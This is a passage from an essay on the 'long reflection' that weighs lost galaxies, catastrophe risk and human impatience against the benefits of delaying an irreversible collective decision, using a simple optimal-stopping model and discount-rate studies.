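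Some galaxies also move permanently out of reach as space expands. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that we could in principle affect anything within 16.5 billion light years, and that this radius shrinks by about one light year each year. The volume within reach shrinks proportionally three times as fast, so we lose about one part in 5.5 billion each year, consistent with Ord's rounded figure of one part in 5 billion. That is about three galaxies a year, out of some 20 billion.

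Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02 per cent of the reachable galaxies, 100 million years about 2 per cent, and a billion years about 20 per cent. These figures assume that the expansion of space keeps accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord argued in *The Precipice* (2020) that the relative loss is what matters. On that view, a year's delay makes up for the loss if it improves what people do in the remaining galaxies by one part in 5 billion.

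For an anti-realist, losing a galaxy matters only if somebody wanted something from it. Ruth might be happy for her descendants to have one galaxy, in which case losing three distant ones a year doesn't matter to her. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible will mind the loss, but should still accept a delay that makes those lives slightly better.

### Catastrophe during the wait

A reader of *For A Deep Reflection* pointed out that a reflection fails completely if everyone dies during it, which should limit how long people are willing to go on. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, or 0.18 per cent a year if spread evenly. His estimate for natural disasters alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, is one in 10,000 per century, or about one in a million a year. Advocates of a long reflection want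 it to start only after humanity has made itself safe, so the risk they have in mind is closer to the lower figure.

How much of this risk counts against waiting depends on what the vote would change. Ord notes that a civilization with independent settlements on many worlds would be much harder to destroy, so a pause on settlement leaves people vulnerable for longer. If Ruth's vote made no difference to the chance of extinction, people would lose only the time they could have spent living under the charter by waiting.

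### Impatience

People also tend to want good things sooner, even when they are certain to get them later. Economists measure this with a discount rate, which is how much less a benefit is worth to someone for each year she has to wait.

In 1981 the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much money they would want in the future instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply yearly discount rates of 345, 120 and 19 per cent. People are also impatient with real money. When the United States shrank its armed forces in the 1990s, it offered many of those leaving a choice between a lump sum and annual payments. John Warner and Saul Pleeter found that more than half of the officers and over 90 per cent of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum, although the annual payments were worth more to anyone with a discount rate below about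 17 per cent.

Discount rates for lives are lower, at least over long periods. In surveys by Maureen Cropper, Sema Aydede and Paul Portney (1994), the typical American treated saving one life now as equal to saving about 45 lives a hundred years from now, a rate of 3.8 per cent a year. But Shane Frederick later showed that the answer depends heavily on the question's wording, and that with some wordings most people value present and future lives equally. Bostrom's models assume rates such as 1.5 or 3 per cent. None of these figures measures how impatient people are to settle a moral question permanently.

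Under exponential discounting, a benefit loses the same proportion of its value with every year of delay, so a benefit *T* years away is worth e^(−*rT*) times as much as one today. Under hyperbolic discounting, it is worth 1/(1 + *kT*) times as much, and the proportion lost with each additional year shrinks. Thaler's respondents fit the hyperbolic pattern better, since their yearly discount rate was much lower over ten years than over a month.

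Hyperbolic discounting makes people change their minds as a date approaches. Suppose Ruth's *k* is 20 per cent. She will take £100 today over £110 next year, because the later sum is worth only £92 to her now. But she will prefer £110 in eleven years to £100 in ten, because they are worth £34 and £33 to her now. After ten years, when she can have the £100 immediately, she will prefer it to waiting for the £110. An exponential discounter never changes her mind just because the date is closer.

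This could make Ruth stop reflecting too soon or too late by the standards of her own plan. She will probably vote earlier than she intended if studying bores her and voting would be a relief, but she may keep putting it off if voting frightens her. Bostrom compares this to someone who has resolved to swim but can't face the cold water. Explaining the swimmer's hesitation with exponential discounting would require a discount rate of about 50 per cent a minute. People may likewise postpone a large and irreversible step when the date for it arrives, and postpone it again on every later date.

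A society could also delay forever without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are never very old or very ill, it may always suit them to wait a few more decades. By the time they are old, younger people with their own reasons for waiting will have replaced them.

### A model of when to stop

The following model is this reference's own illustration, not a published result. It multiplies each of the saturating and logarithmic curves for the value of Ruth's vote after *T* years by e^(−*rT*), where *r* is the proportion of that value lost with each year of waiting. She should stop reflecting when the product is highest.

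The saturating curve simplifies to 1 − 0.5e^(−0.1*T*), so the product is:

e^(−*rT*) − 0.5e^(−(0.1 + *r*)*T*)

At its highest point, the slope is zero:

−*r*e^(−*rT*) + 0.5(0.1 + *r*)e^(−(0.1 + *r*)*T*) = 0

Dividing by e^(−*rT*) gives 0.5(0.1 + *r*)e^(−0.1*T*) = *r*, and therefore:

*T* = 10 ln(0.5(0.1 + *r*)/*r*)

For the logarithmic curve, the same steps give (1 + *T*)(10 + ln(1 + *T*)) = 1/*r*. This equation has no equally simple solution, but trying different values of *T* quickly gives the answer.

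| Yearly cost of waiting | Best stop, saturating curve | Best stop, logarithmic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | vote now | vote now |
| 2% | 11 years | 3 years |
| 0.18% (one in six per century) | 33 years | 39 years |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 69 years |
| One in a million (natural disasters) | 110 years | 48,000 years |
| One in five billion (lost galaxies) | 190 years | 170 million years |

Ruth should reflect for another year if that would improve her vote by a larger percentage than she would lose by waiting. On both curves, her vote at first improves by 10 per cent a year, so if she would lose more than that, she should vote at once. The yearly gains fall below 2 per cent within about three years on the logarithmic curve and after eleven on the saturating curve. But the saturating curve's gains later shrink to almost nothing, while the logarithmic curve's never quite do. When the yearly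 loss from waiting is already small, making it ten times smaller adds only about 23 years to the best wait on the saturating curve, but makes it about nine times as long on the logarithmic curve.

If waiting loses 2 per cent a year, the best wait on the saturating curve is never longer than about twelve years, however fast or slowly Ruth corrects her mistakes. If she corrects them ten times as fast, perhaps with a good AI adviser, she should stop after about three years because she has nearly finished. If she corrects them ten times as slowly, she should vote now, because waiting loses more than it gains. Bostrom found the same pattern for AI safety, where the best wait is longest when progress is neither very fast nor very slow. His formula becomes the one above, with today's death rate as *r*, if the initial risk is 50 per cent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year, and almost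 nobody dies after a successful launch.

Ruth may not know which curve she is on. If waiting loses her 0.1 per cent a year, this hardly matters, because planning for the wrong curve leaves her only 1 or 2 per cent below the best result. It matters a great deal if galaxies are the only thing lost by waiting. In that case, if she stops after 190 years and the logarithmic curve was right, her vote is worth 0.76 when it could have been worth 1.40. If she waits 170 million years and the saturating curve was right, she loses only about 3 per cent. Under the model, someone who cared only about galaxies should therefore wait an extremely long time in case the logarithmic curve is right.

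Taking that advice literally would be a mistake, because it relies on a simple formula holding for 170 million years, several hundred times as long as our species has existed. Whoever cast the vote at the end would also presumably have very different standards from Ruth's, and she might have no reason to prefer that person's vote to her own.

Hyperbolic discounting changes the lengths only slightly, but it can lead people to stop earlier than they planned. With *k* at 2 per cent on the saturating curve, Ruth would plan today to reflect for 13 years. When she reached the eleventh year, however, the immediate loss from waiting would feel as large as it did at the start, and she would vote then.

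### Whether medicine has to wait

An advocate of long reflection can reply that most of these losses arise only if everything has to wait. Postponing Ruth's charter doesn't delay cancer trials. In an interview that MichaelA excerpts, MacAskill imagines people fixing poverty and other especially bad problems before the reflection begins. *For A Deep Reflection* agrees that nobody could stop progress for a thousand years, and proposes only that people reflect before they spread through the cosmos and transform it.

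This seems right for the charter. In the model, if people can have medicine and prosperity first, the yearly loss from waiting might fall from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent or less. Ruth might well accept that loss for decades of reflection.

The reply works less well when the benefit and the danger come from the same step. The cures Bostrom describes come from superintelligence, and launching it could be irreversible. People may be able to get some of the benefits separately, since narrower AI systems might produce treatments for ageing first. In Bostrom's example, people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. A fifty-year wait would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years at today's rates. But Bostrom doesn't expect such treatments to arrive quickly, because they need long trials and then have to reach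 billions of people.

Solving the urgent problems first could also change what people come to value. Lukas Gloor, commenting on *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, observed that people often become dedicated altruists out of a kind of desperation about the state of the world. If nobody is poor or ill, fewer people may form that identity. Gloor thought this was neither good nor bad in itself. Ruth might disagree, since she learned much of what she cares about by looking after dying patients, but she would hardly keep people ill so that others could learn from them.

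### Whether a waiting society would think well

In *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, Larks doubts that people would keep thinking well during a long pause. Larks admits that the proposal doesn't clearly forbid economic growth, but expects a ban on settling space to limit resources eventually. Larks also thinks future generations could easily interpret the proposal as hostile to growth.

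In an economy that has stopped growing, one person can get richer only if someone else gets poorer. Larks expects people in such an economy to spend less effort producing things and more on political struggles over who gets what. Moral arguments are useful in those struggles, but someone who argues for a larger share has chosen the conclusion in advance. Larks also shares Dai's worry that people would reason worse without competition, and thinks this already happens more in universities than in private companies, which lose money when they ignore reality.

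Larks also mentions Japan, which largely closed itself to the outside world for more than two centuries and, to Larks's knowledge, made no great advance as a result. That slightly understates Japan's achievements, since the mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants there in 1683, around the same time as Leibniz did in Europe. But Japan did fall far behind in industry and weapons.

The economy could keep growing for a long time during a pause on settling other planets. According to Ord, humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, while the Earth receives about 200,000 trillion watts of sunlight. If energy use grew by 2 per cent a year, it would reach that limit in about 490 years. The economy could therefore grow throughout a thirty-year pause, though it probably couldn't keep growing in the same way throughout a thousand-year one.

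Even a small loss of good judgment would matter, however. If stagnation made the eventual vote 1 per cent worse each year, this would have the same effect in the model as adding one percentage point to the yearly loss from waiting. Someone who had counted only the lost galaxies would then stop after 17 years instead of 190 on the saturating curve, and after 7 years instead of 170 million on the logarithmic one. Larks does not estimate the size of the effect, which would be very hard to measure, but anyone who proposes a wait of centuries needs some reason to think it is close to zero.

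MacAskill hopes migration would check bad ideas, since people tend to move to societies where life is better. Larks objects that a society without children could be slightly happier than its neighbours and attract their grown-up children, although it couldn't survive if every society copied it. MacAskill also suggests that rules might have to stop any one country from becoming too populous. The most attractive countries might then have to turn people away, and migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

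Larks argues for reflecting while growth and space settlement continue. This argument supports growth much better than settlement, because people can test their ideas by running hospitals, companies and cities on Earth without launching spacecraft that nobody can recall. Delaying settlement would still require enforcing a ban on launches, with the dangers Hanson describes.

### Whether impatience is a mistake

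If medicine doesn't have to wait, impatience may be the largest remaining drawback of waiting for many people. In 1928 Frank Ramsey called it "ethically indefensible" to count later enjoyments for less than earlier ones, and said the habit came merely from a weakness of the imagination. A convinced anti-realist can ignore the moral criticism, but she should take the point about imagination seriously. If Ruth cares less about a later benefit only because she can't picture it clearly, she is making something close to a factual mistake, which she would probably want to correct.

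Some people try to correct their impatience. In a study published in 2006, Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank in the Philippines that offered 710 customers a savings account they couldn't withdraw from until they reached a date or amount they had chosen. The account paid no extra interest, but 28 per cent opened one. Those customers seem to have had a meta-preference against their impatience. The rest may have been content with theirs, or may have wanted access to their money in an emergency.

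Ruth was calm when she planned 13 years of study, but she may also have forgotten how dull the studying would be. Her calmness is therefore not enough reason to favor the plan when she later grows impatient. She would do better to ask whether she still agrees with the plan or with her impatience when she remembers both clearly. If she still agrees with the plan, she could make it harder to vote early, just as the savers made it harder to withdraw.

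People may also endorse some of their impatience and reject the rest. Ruth might be comfortable wanting her cello this year, but ashamed to think that a settler's pain matters less because it will happen in 2150. She might care less about the settler because he is a stranger, but that isn't impatience, since it would apply equally to a stranger alive today. Her discount rate for her own pleasures tells us little about her rate for the charter's effects on other people. Suppose waiting has no other drawback. If she would discount those effects by 2 per cent a year, the model implies stopping after 11 years or 3. If on reflection she would discount them by only 0.1 per cent, it implies stopping after 39 or 69.
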